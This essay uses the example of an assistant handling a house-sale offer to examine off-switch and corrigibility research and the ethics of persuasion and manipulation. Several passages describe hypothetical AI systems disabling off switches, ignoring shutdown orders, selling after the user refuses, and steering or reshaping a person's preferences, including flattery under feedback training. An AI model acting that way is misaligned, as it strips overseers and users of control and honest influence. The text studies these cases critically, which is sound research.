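The assistant can be nearly certain that Ines would stop counting the tax against the house once she understood her mistake. It can be almost as sure that she would want to see what similar houses have sold for before she answered the buyer. Both predictions hold on almost any sensible way of reflecting, and if she is awake, she can confirm them in a minute. She would probably then ask for a higher price if she decided to sell, though she might not if her debts were so pressing that she would accept less for a quick and certain sale.

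The assistant could also tell her that people tend to ask more for things they own than they would pay to get them. That might help her examine her reluctance. But the mug experiment doesn't show how much attachment is too much, so the assistant shouldn't use it as a reason to give her attachment to the house less weight.

Suppose the assistant has read years of her email and puts the chance that she would decide to sell after long thought at 70%. To justify that figure, it would need evidence that when it gives a 70% chance to a conclusion someone might reach after long thought, the person reaches it about seven times in ten. A good record of predicting her survey answers or grocery orders wouldn't provide that evidence.

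Part of the remaining 30% may come from what the assistant doesn't know about Ines, and more emails might reduce that part. The rest may come from the fact that she could think it over for months in different sensible ways, some of which would lead her to sell the house and others to keep it. More emails won't help with that. If she asks the assistant what she would eventually decide, it should tell her that the answer may depend on how she thinks it over.

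## When waiting for a slow decision is worth its cost

The offer expires tonight, whatever Ines would eventually conclude. Her assistant can accept it, refuse it, or wait for her to decide. Waiting lets her correct the assistant's guess, but it takes time, and she may still reach a decision she would reject after longer thought. A small calculation with invented numbers helps show when waiting is worthwhile.

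### Sell, refuse or wait

Suppose for now that Ines has a reflected judgment about the sale, and that we score the outcomes by it. Selling is worth +10 if it is right by that judgment and −20 if it is wrong, since she would struggle to get the house back. Refusing is worth 0. The assistant puts the probability that selling is right at 0.6.

If the assistant sells now, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Refusing is better, even though the assistant thinks selling is probably right. Selling is better than refusing only when the probability that selling is right is above two-thirds.

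If the assistant waits, Ines decides. Let *e* be the chance that she gets it wrong, either by refusing a sale that is right or by agreeing to one that is wrong, and let *c* be the cost of the delay. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 − *c* = 6 − 14*e* − *c*.

If *e* is 0.25, this comes to 2.5 − *c*, so waiting is the best option as long as *c* is less than 2.5. If she would get it wrong more than about 43% of the time, waiting is worse than refusing even when the delay does no harm.

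Waiting might add interest to Ines's debts and give her a bad night's sleep. It also risks losing the buyer, but if he leaves, she ends up where refusing would have put her. At a probability of 0.6, that risk can therefore reduce the benefit of waiting, but it can't by itself make waiting worse than refusing, and it doesn't justify selling.

### What confidence does

Now suppose the assistant has read more of her email and raises its probability to 0.95.

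| Option | Value at 0.6 | Value at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell now | −2 | 8.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, if Ines never errs | 6 − *c* | 9.5 − *c* |
| Wait, if Ines errs one time in four | 2.5 − *c* | 6.875 − *c* |

If Ines errs one time in four, selling now is worth 8.5 and waiting at most 6.875. She would prevent a few bad sales but turn down many more good ones. However, if the right choice is that clear, she may see it too and err less often. If delay costs nothing, waiting is again the better choice when her chance of error is below about 9.5%.

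The 0.95 might also be wrong, since nobody has yet shown that assistants can reliably predict reflected judgments. If the true probability is 0.6, an assistant that sells at once loses 2 on average, when it could have had 2.5 − *c* by waiting. Because it is overconfident, it also skips the step that would have exposed its mistake. Even if *c* were 0, the chance that its 0.95 ought to be 0.6 would have to be more than about one in four for waiting to be the better choice. An assistant that took this doubt seriously would already have reported a lower probability, so the danger comes from an assistant that doesn't doubt its estimate.

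### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a similar model to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. A robot can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best by the human's preferences, but it doesn't know how she values the action. She knows, but she can't simply write her preferences down for it.

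"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human always chooses correctly and waiting costs nothing, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human allows the action only if it is good for her and otherwise presses the switch, which prevents the harm. The gain from waiting is the smaller of what the robot expects to gain from the action when it is good and what it expects to lose when it is bad. For Ines, if the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 probability of being good, these amounts are 6 and 8, so waiting gains 6. At 0.95 they are 9.5 and 1, so waiting gains only 1. Under these assumptions, confidence weakens the robot's reason to wait but removes it only when the robot is certain.

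But people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. They modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If Ines erred in that way and turned down one good sale in four, she would agree to only one bad sale in ten, and waiting would be worth 3.7 − *c*. That is optimistic for someone tired and grieving. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that people err mostly when little is at stake and derived a formula for any pattern of error. The expression 6 − 14*e* is a special case of that formula, with a cost of delay added.

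Developers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that some uncertainty is necessary, since a robot that is sure what a fallible human wants has no reason to leave its off switch enabled.

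### A misleading answer and a missing fact

The result is sensitive to small errors. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant called Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. The expected value is 40 if Rob books it outright and 40.5 if he asks her first. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of misrepresenting what she wants, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, he does better by booking without asking.

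Neth also distinguishes an assistant that defers to a person's answer, and so does what they say, from one that only listens and can still do something else. Suppose an assistant that only listens is 95% sure that Ines should sell the house, and believes she is wrong one time in four. If she says no, it should lower its probability only to about 86%. It would still calculate the value of selling as 5.9, so it would sell the house despite her refusal. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that such a machine would have a reason to hear us out.

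Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that a machine may have reason to act without asking even when the human never reasons badly, if each has information the other lacks. In their example, a woman who wants to delete some files knows which version of the operating system she has, and her AI assistant has access to the version the deletion code was written for. Code for the old version does little harm on the new one, but code for the new version crashes the old one. The expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, and 7/4 if it runs old code without asking and asks only before running new code.

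They also proved that if either party can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make every decision. This supports letting Ines decide, because the assistant can pass on what it knows more easily than she can. But in some of their games, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information made the best strategy less deferential. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study cases where several machines interact and waiting may give a rival the advantage.

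### What obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* what is lost when a machine always obeys. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she wants, but her orders don't always serve it. One robot obeys every order, while another estimates what she wants from all her orders so far and does whatever best fits that estimate.

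If the second robot has a correct model of her and makes the best possible estimate of what she wants, it does at least as well as the obedient robot, and better if she makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative. The obedient robot misses these gains because they come only from sometimes disobeying her.

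The advantage can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations, robots with such gaps disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient one. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did well in the end. An assistant whose model of Ines covers prices, debts and repairs but not her parents could mistake every sign of reluctance for an error and overrule her.

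Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys while checking whether its orders make sense under its model. If too many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders protected robots whose models had gaps without holding back the others. Milli and colleagues concluded that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

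Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that some faults would pass the trial. If a robot can't tell two actions apart, it may count its predictions of a person as perfect when they aren't. Suppose Ines's assistant records both "refuse" and "ask for more time" as "not selling". It could predict "not selling" correctly every time, then send a refusal on the night she wants an extension.

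Carey argues more broadly that uncertainty leads a machine to defer only if it is uncertain about the right things. In one of his examples, a robot has a 10% chance of a programming error that makes it value a harmful outcome. When the error is present, the robot ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that the harm is a benefit. The human then has no strategy with a positive expected value. If the robot must obey the shutdown order whatever it calculates, she has a strategy with an expected value of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid situations in which she could give the order. Carey therefore wanted a stop mechanism that was small enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system was wrong, and that the machine had no incentive to get round.

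The equivalent for Ines is a rule that the assistant may not accept an offer without her explicit consent. The rule would sometimes lose her a good sale, but it would work just as well if the assistant's probability of 0.95 should have been 0.6. A rule that let the assistant sell whenever the probability was high enough would fail when that probability was wrong.

### How often to ask

An assistant that asked for consent to everything would be useless. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug or rinse a plate. If answering takes the owner effort, even a robot whose only goal is to do what its owner wants will sometimes act without checking.

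Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this trade-off into assistants based on language models. Before asking a question, the assistant predicts the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the assistant predicts the answers from its beliefs about the user. If it wrongly assigns a high probability to Ines wanting to sell, it will also expect her to say so, and it won't ask.

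Current models seem to ask more questions than they need to. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. When limited to one to three questions, the models kept 86–94% of the score they got when they could ask freely. The burden on users fell by 36–73%, on a measure that gives a penalty for each question and a larger one if the question is hard to read or unnecessary. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%.

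The simulated users in these tests already had preferences and revealed them when asked. Ines has to think before she can answer, and that thinking takes effort. The assistant can make it easier by asking early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research which found that how well people do a task depends on when they are interrupted. If the assistant asks at eight in the evening, Ines has four hours to think, but if it waits until ten to midnight, her answer will mostly reflect how tired she is.

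### Choices that close off other choices

The calculation so far assumes that tonight is the only chance to decide. If Ines could cancel a sale for a week at a cost of 3, and would notice any mistake in time, a wrong sale would cost 3 instead of 20. At a probability of 0.6, selling now would then be worth 4.8 and waiting would be worth 4.2 − *c*. Selling first and letting her cancel would be better, but only if the assistant had her permission to sell.

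The assistant has much more reason to wait when an action is permanent. Neth discusses an AI that is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange forever. If the AI thinks our answers might mislead it, it may go ahead without asking, even though we would very much want it to ask.

Refusing may also be worth more than 0, because Ines could still sell later. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a similar offer next month, and that with a month to think she would choose wrongly only one time in ten. Refusing tonight is then worth 2.3. The advantage of waiting over refusing falls from 2.5 to about 0.6, not counting any loss from the delay, because she may get another chance to decide even if she refuses. If her creditors will force a sale before another offer could come, refusing also closes off options and could be worth less than 0.

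### Buying time

The assistant can also try to extend the deadline. If an extension reduces Ines's chance of error from 0.25 to 0.1, it is worth 14 × 0.15 = 2.1 to her, so she should be willing to give up nearly that much for it, perhaps by accepting a slightly lower price.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, learned the value of such holding actions from software that their research group used for more than six months. Each researcher had an agent, called Friday, that told colleagues whether its user would make it to a meeting. In the first version, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had agents act on their own if the user didn't answer within five minutes. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting this way.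 Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

They addressed this by having the agent plan a sequence of steps. It could ask the user, postpone the meeting if no answer came, ask again, and decide for itself only if waiting longer became too harmful. Each postponement counted against the plan, so one adequate delay was better than 50 short ones. Similarly, Ines's assistant should ask the buyer for enough time that Ines could plausibly decide, such as until Friday, rather than for another hour every hour.

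Ines also needs a way to say she wants more time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a robot that proposes actions over many rounds to a human who can only approve or shut it down. The robot may stay on after a shutdown order because its next proposal might be better. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves this, since a shutdown order then means the human doesn't want any more proposals. If Ines can answer only yes or no, the assistant can't tell whether "no" means she refuses the offer or wants more time.

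### Instructions for when she can't decide

If the buyer won't wait and Ines has fallen asleep, the assistant must either sell or refuse. If it has already asked whether she would rather lose him or risk selling too soon, it can use her answer to adjust the value of a wrong sale. The current value of −20 makes a wrong sale twice as bad as a right one is good. If she said that losing this buyer worries her as much as selling too soon, −10 might be fairer, and selling now would be worth 2 instead of −2.

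That answer describes her priorities but doesn't authorise a sale. A full instruction would do both, such as "If I'm asleep at midnight and he won't wait, accept, but only at this price." Scerri and colleagues found that their users wanted this kind of control, and let them forbid or require particular actions in advance. Like Carey's stop mechanism, such an instruction doesn't depend on the assistant's estimate of what the user wants.

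Advance instructions can go out of date. If the buyer adds a condition at eleven o'clock, the assistant can't assume that Ines's permission still covers the sale. She may also give the instruction as hastily as she would have made the decision. But she would at least have made the choice herself, and she could change it until midnight.

### Deciding for herself

Expected value measures only how the sale turns out, not who decided on it. One could add a bonus, *v*, for Ines making the decision herself. With the assistant at 0.95 and her chance of error at 0.25, waiting would be better if *v* exceeded 1.625 + *c*. She might set *v* near zero for renewing the house insurance and very high for selling the house.

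Even with a bonus, a large enough gain could outweigh her say. On Feinberg's view of her authority over her own life, an assistant that sold after she refused would wrong her even if the sale turned out well. The calculation also assumes there is a right answer for her to find. If sensible ways of reflecting would lead her to different conclusions, her decision can't be wrong by the standard of her reflected judgment, and the purpose of waiting is to let her settle the question.

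If she has that kind of authority, a clear refusal rules out the sale, whatever the probability. The assistant can still use the calculation to judge how long to wait, how much to offer for an extension, and which questions to ask her before she goes to bed.

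## Where help with thinking becomes manipulation

An assistant can leave every decision to Ines and still get a particular result by changing what she decides. It might argue that she should distrust a buyer who won't wait until Friday. Or it might show her, at eleven at night, photographs of her parents in the garden until she can't bear to sell. In both cases, Ines herself refuses the buyer. Most people would find the argument acceptable and object to the photographs, but philosophers disagree about what makes the difference.

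*Persuasion* means changing someone's mind through communication, whether with good reasons or by other means. *Manipulation* is influence that fails to respect the person's own reasoning. This definition leaves open what respect requires, and several philosophers have proposed more exact tests.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking what was affecting them. Ines can take reasons and threats into account because they are made openly, but she can't do this with hidden influence. If she finds out about it later, she will feel tricked.

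Lying is one form of hidden influence, but a manipulator can also play on feelings or exploit mental shortcuts. For example, Ines's assistant could tell her nothing false but mention the cheapest recent sale on her street first, so that the offer looked generous by comparison.

Susser and colleagues think some nudges are manipulative. Putting fruit at eye level plausibly is, because it is meant to work without people noticing, while a nutrition label isn't, since it informs people openly and helps them decide. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good. By their test, an assistant that placed a draft request for an extension above the accept and refuse buttons should tell Ines why it put the draft there.

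Some apparent manipulation isn't hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from Barnhill (2014). Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that she will make her parents "sick with fear", knowing how guilty this makes her feel, and she cancels. In a case from Gorin (2014), a man is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his aim. She relapses, and he gets the promotion.

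Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping and temptation are usually failed attempts at hidden manipulation. That doesn't fit Gorin's case, because the rival never tries to hide anything. They also say that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account when they decide. But a recovering alcoholic may know exactly what her rival is doing and still be unable to resist.

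Klenk concedes that the hidden-influence view has the advantage of explaining how manipulation differs from coercion. If manipulation need not be hidden, it is hard to say what is wrong with visible influence that a person goes along with willingly, and if she goes along unwillingly, the influence looks like coercion. But an assistant could pass the hidden-influence test too easily. It could put a notice above the photographs explaining that they tend to make people reluctant to sell, and Ines might read the notice, look at the photographs and still refuse the offer in tears.

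The definition also requires an intention, which makes it hard to apply to AI. Training might have led an assistant to use family photographs because they keep users talking, without anyone intending it to use them on Ines.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk's own test concerns how the influencer chooses a method. He first called manipulation "careless" influence, but that word suggested laziness, which hardly describes a skilled manipulator. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) therefore replaces carelessness with indifference. Influence is manipulative if it serves to produce some effect on a person and the aim of showing her reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. Gorin's rival, for example, uses whatever will make his colleague drink, and a recommender system selects whatever video will keep a viewer watching, whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch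 it.

This test doesn't require intent, since a system can have the function of keeping people engaged even if no individual designer meant to exploit anyone. The photographs also count as manipulation under it, with or without the notice, if the assistant chose them only because they work.

It has more trouble with good arguments made from bad motives. Gorin describes a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks sound arguments will win. Klenk counts this as manipulation because she would switch to anything more effective. That is a fair criticism of her, but her voters hear the same arguments a sincere politician would give them and can weigh them just as well.

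Many AI assistants resemble the politician. Suppose Ines's assistant corrects her mistake about the inheritance tax because its training rewarded replies that users rated highly. The assistant may not have corrected her in order to reveal reasons to her, but it would be odd to say it manipulated her by telling her the truth. Klenk acknowledges the danger of classing too much generative AI as manipulative. He suggests comparing the method used with the one somebody would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. The tax correction easily passes this test.

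But the politician's speech does too, so the comparison tests particular messages but not the disposition behind them. A developer should care about both. An assistant that tells the truth only when doing so gets good ratings may tell Ines something false when she would prefer to hear it.

Janice's father, Mike, is a difficult case for Klenk too. Mike believes she ought to feel guilty about frightening her parents. If their fear is a reason for her to stay at home, he is showing her a reason, however clumsily. He seems to go wrong by going on about it for a whole weekend after she has understood it.

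An assistant can also mislead someone by choosing which good reasons to give. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that advertisers and political campaigns risk misleading people when they choose which audience sees which argument, even if every argument is sound. Ines's assistant could give her three sound reasons to wait and withhold three equally sound reasons to sell. She would naturally assume she had heard a fair sample of the reasons.

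### Honest arguments at the wrong moment

Even if the assistant argues openly, uses only good reasons and covers both sides, Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that it could still treat Ines paternalistically. Giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it stems from distrust of her ability to reason, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on matters that are hers to work out.

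Help can be intrusive partly because it comes too soon. Suppose Ines has just sat down at the kitchen table with her parents' letters and a list of her debts. The assistant doubts she will see the financial point unaided, so it lays out the whole case before she has read the first letter. Everything it tells her is true, but she has lost the chance to find and weigh the considerations herself, and she can tell the assistant didn't expect her to manage.

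*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that offering someone reasons can be disrespectful, but holds that this is wrong because it goes against her will, not because it undermines the value of her life. The two explanations can lead to different conclusions. If Ines asks for every argument at once, giving them to her does not go against her will, even if she would have gained something by thinking alone first. If she asks the assistant to keep quiet until ten, it wrongs her by arguing at nine. An assistant can apply the reply's explanation fairly easily by asking her whether she wants its view now or later.

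Bondy (2024) adds that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic: roughly, it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge or understanding. That description fits an assistant that argues with Ines to help her see her finances more clearly. Klenk's test fits better if the assistant argues to get her to keep the house, regardless of what she comes to understand.

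Withholding an argument can also be disrespectful. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts from the premise that engaging people with reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If that is right, an assistant that withheld its argument because it thought Ines was too tired to follow it would be acting on the same distrust that Tsai objects to.

Tsai's conditions work badly when there is a deadline. Ines may not have had a proper chance to think by midnight, but if an assistant waited until she had, its arguments would come after the offer had lapsed. The conditions also miss some of the worst influence. They wouldn't catch an assistant that praised Ines's judgment to hurry her into selling, because the praise would convey complete confidence in her. Tsai was describing a kind of paternalism, so this isn't a flaw in his argument, but an assistant needs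 to pass other tests as well.

### Approval after the event

Asking Ines later whether she approves of how the assistant influenced her might not settle these disputes, because the influence may have produced her approval, as with the pension default. The test relies on *reflective endorsement*, which is a person's approval, after careful thought, of a choice or of a change in her own views. Its appeal is that Ines is the judge, rather than a developer or a philosopher.

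An example with invented scores illustrates the problem. Suppose an assistant can either leave Ines's preferences alone or spend a year cultivating her taste for whatever its developer sells. If it leaves them alone, she will lead a life that she scores at 6 out of 10. If it cultivates the new taste, she would score the resulting life at 2 by her present preferences but 10 by her new ones.

| Option | Score by old preferences | Score by new preferences |
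|---|---|---|
| Leave her preferences alone | 6 | 6, since they stay the same |
| Cultivate a taste for the developer's products | 2 | 10 |
| Put her through a long course in music | 3 | 9 |

Judging the assistant by her new preferences rewards it for changing her. Her old preferences would rule out the change, because 2 is less than 6, but they would also rule out the music course, which sounds tedious to her now and which she would come to love. Small differences in the scores don't distinguish the two changes, since the music course could also score 2 beforehand and 10 afterwards. The reason one change is acceptable and the other is not must be how each comes about.

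### When an AI can change what it is supposed to satisfy

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. But the assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it does that better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling happy about it, which would horrify her earlier self.

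Researchers usually model an AI's decisions with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can score well under one and badly under another. If no course of action is best under every reward function, the model by itself doesn't determine what the AI should do.

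In their simplest example, the AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates the idea at first, so he scores the first step −100. But that step turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and with his new preferences he scores every further step +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total becomes positive at the third step, which makes influencing him worthwhile.

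Carroll and colleagues prove that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Their result covers cases with two reward functions, in which one action irreversibly moves the person from the first to the second. If the AI can achieve a higher average score in the long run after the move, then an AI that adds up current scores and plans far enough ahead will always make it. Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait raises a reader's score immediately and reduces her trust in the site later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it every time.

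They compare eight things an AI could maximise and find a fault in each.

| What the AI aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The best total, scoring each step by the person's preferences at the time | It pays to make people easier to please |
| The best total by the person's final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The best total by the person's initial preferences | Old preferences become fixed, even if the person would have outgrown them |
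| The best total by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone do better than that |
| The best total by current preferences, without altering how they develop | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The best score for the next step alone | The AI is less capable and still has reason to use clickbait |
| The best total by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
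| A course that every set of preferences the person could come to have rates at least as high as doing nothing, with no further improvement possible for one set except at another's expense | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Scoring an AI by a person's final preferences is the test of later approval. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this test, because people rate a reply after reading it. Without special precautions, such training rewards a model for winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as scoring by preferences chosen as correct. Even if everyone accepted that choice of preferences, an AI that pursued them might still lead the person away from them.

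An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows that the same thing can happen with initial preferences. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could push him into it, but once he is a poet he will hate the life and score every step at −10. An AI that judged only by his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one. So honouring someone's old preferences can require changing their preferences as well as preserving them.

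The proposal in the last row of the table is the most cautious. It would let an assistant tell Ines about her tax mistake, since she would presumably welcome the correction both before and after receiving it. But it would rule out the developer's products and the music course, because both score below 6 by her present preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story while keeping all of Bob's numbers the same can make the influence seem desirable. They therefore suspect that the right objective sometimes can't be determined from the formal structure. Better data wouldn't solve this, since they had already assumed that the AI knew every preference the person might come to have. They list as a limitation that their model can't directly represent what people think about how an AI changes them.

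### Limits on how an assistant changes someone

Kanwal and Tran try to supply what scores leave out. They measure reflective endorsement by judging what happened over some period by the person's preferences at the end of it. Measured dissatisfaction rises if, by those final preferences, she would rather that some readily available part of what happened had gone differently. An assistant is acceptable only if this dissatisfaction stays below a set tolerance.

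On its own, this requirement only tests for later approval, and Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist, would still pass. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other requirements. The assistant may move someone's preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. It also may not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate, on average. Kanwal and Tran also want it to avoid setting her short-term wants against her long-term values, and to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

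The requirement about beliefs is the most useful of these. The assistant would fail it if it cultivated Ines's new tastes by exaggerating what the products do, while an honest music teacher would pass. Bob's case would also fail, assuming that his conspiracy theories are false. But if the assistant told Ines no lies and relied on repetition and good timing, this requirement wouldn't rule that out, so the limit on how far it may move her would have to. That limit could also rule out a good education, which may move her just as far.

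In response, Kanwal and Tran suggest varying the baseline, so that an educational assistant is compared with a human tutor, who would also have changed the student. That gives the right result for the music course, but only because somebody has already classed it as education. They present their requirements as one possible set and leave open how to measure each quantity and where to set the limits. They also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline in some cases, such as addiction, where letting a person's preferences develop on their own may do harm.

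Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry about the opposite danger, that assistants will hold people back. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, model a user's values (*V*), the assistant's picture of those values (*M*), and the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions (*E*). For one user and one assistant, the rates of change are

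d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) and d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*).

Here *w* is how quickly the user learns from her surroundings, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in the equations it is how strongly the assistant pulls the user back towards the person it remembers.

If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up trailing them by a distance of *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*). Tomašev and colleagues use default values of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for *w* in their simulations. These give a lag of 40*v*, twice the 20*v* that would result if the assistant exerted no pull. They also prove that in this model the user's losses always grow as α grows. Updating the assistant's picture faster reduces the harm.

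The user may not notice anything wrong, because the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them settles at *v*/λ no matter how strong the pull is. If she judges the assistant by how well it seems to know her, it will look equally good whether it is holding her back a little or a lot.

All of this assumes that moving towards *E* is an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, as when human rights erode, and that an anchor in the past might then protect people. Applied to Ines's tastes, their model would assume which preferences were better. The model gives assistants a good reason to keep their picture of users up to date, but it doesn't show which changes they should encourage.

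### Choosing for someone you have not yet become

People faced this difficulty long before AI did. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Prospective parents can't work out what parenthood would be worth to them, because they don't yet know what it is like and will judge it by different values once they do.

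Moving out of a family house could be such an experience for Ines. Five years from now, she might be thankful that she sold it and moved to a flat by the sea, or equally thankful that she stayed. If so, her later approval would support whichever choice she had made, so it couldn't help her choose tonight. Paul suggests that people can decide such questions partly by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. Ines can ask herself that. An assistant would be answering for her if it closed off the discovery by trying to keep her as she is, or if it steered her towards the sale because she would later thank it.

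Richard Pettigrew proposes a more systematic answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He holds that a rational person should weigh the values of her past, present and future selves and choose whatever does best overall. Tomašev and colleagues observe that an assistant that learns only from someone's history gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones.

In a simplified version with only two selves, let *p* be the weight on Ines's new preferences and 1 − *p* the weight on her old ones. The developer's products then score 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*, and the music course scores 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 6*p*. Leaving her alone scores 6 at any weight. Both changes score above 6 exactly when *p* is above one half, so no value of *p* favors the music course over leaving her alone without also favoring the products.

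That counts against giving an assistant Pettigrew's formula as a complete rule. If the formula put enough weight on Ines's future values, the assistant would have good reason to turn her into someone who is easy to please. This problem isn't an objection to his theory as a guide for Ines herself, since he is concerned with how a person should choose when her own values may change.

The music course differs from the products in fairly ordinary ways. Ines enrols knowing that the course is meant to change her taste. Her teacher can explain why one performance is better than another, and she can disagree or leave. The assistant chose what to show her for its effect on sales, and she never agreed to let it try to change her tastes. None of these facts is decisive on its own. Children don't choose to go to school, so consent can't be a condition of all education. But Ines is an adult, and her assistant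 can ask her before it tries to change what she wants.

### From answering a question to hiding the offer

Ines's assistant could influence her tonight in mild ways or drastic ones, and the tests object at different points.

| What the assistant does | Is it hidden influence? | Is it indifferent to reasons? | Is it persuasion that Tsai would call paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers her question about local prices | No | No | No, because she asked |
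| Volunteers that she owes the tax either way | No | No | Probably not |
| Argues hard against deciding by the deadline | No, if it is open about its aim | Only if it would use bad arguments just as readily | Yes, if it cuts in early because it doubts her |
| Shows her photographs to make her wait | Yes, unless it explains why | Yes, if it chose them only for their effect | No, because it isn't offering reasons |
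| Withholds the offer | Yes | Yes | No, because it isn't offering reasons |

Even the answer about prices can influence her without her knowledge, for example if she asks what similar houses have sold for and the assistant lists only the highest prices. The assistant should give the range and say how it chose the examples.

The assistant rarely needs to apologize for volunteering the fact about the tax, since she can easily check it. But if it interrupted her every few minutes with another small correction, she would soon conclude that it didn't trust her to think.

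The tests disagree most when the assistant argues hard against the deadline. Suppose it tells Ines that buyers often set deadlines to stop sellers from thinking, that this buyer has already raised his offer once, and that nobody should sell a house at midnight. If it believes all this and admits that it is trying to talk her into waiting, Susser and colleagues have no grounds for calling it manipulation. Klenk would compare the assistant's case with the one made by somebody who only wanted to show her the reasons, and that person would surely have mentioned that the buyer might really leave. For Tsai, it matters whether Ines had begun to weigh the deadline herself before the assistant started.

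The assistant can largely satisfy all three by asking first, making the case once with the best opposing point included, and stopping when she tells it to. It should also keep the case short. If it presented thirty sound arguments, she might give in simply because she couldn't answer them all.

Showing Ines photographs isn't always manipulative. Brandt thought that people should picture the facts vividly before trusting a desire, and a photograph of the garden may remind her of something she would regret forgetting. Someone who wanted to help her understand each choice would show her both the garden and the damp in the back bedroom, when she could look at them calmly. An assistant that shows her only the garden, and waits until she is tired, is using the pictures to steer her decision.

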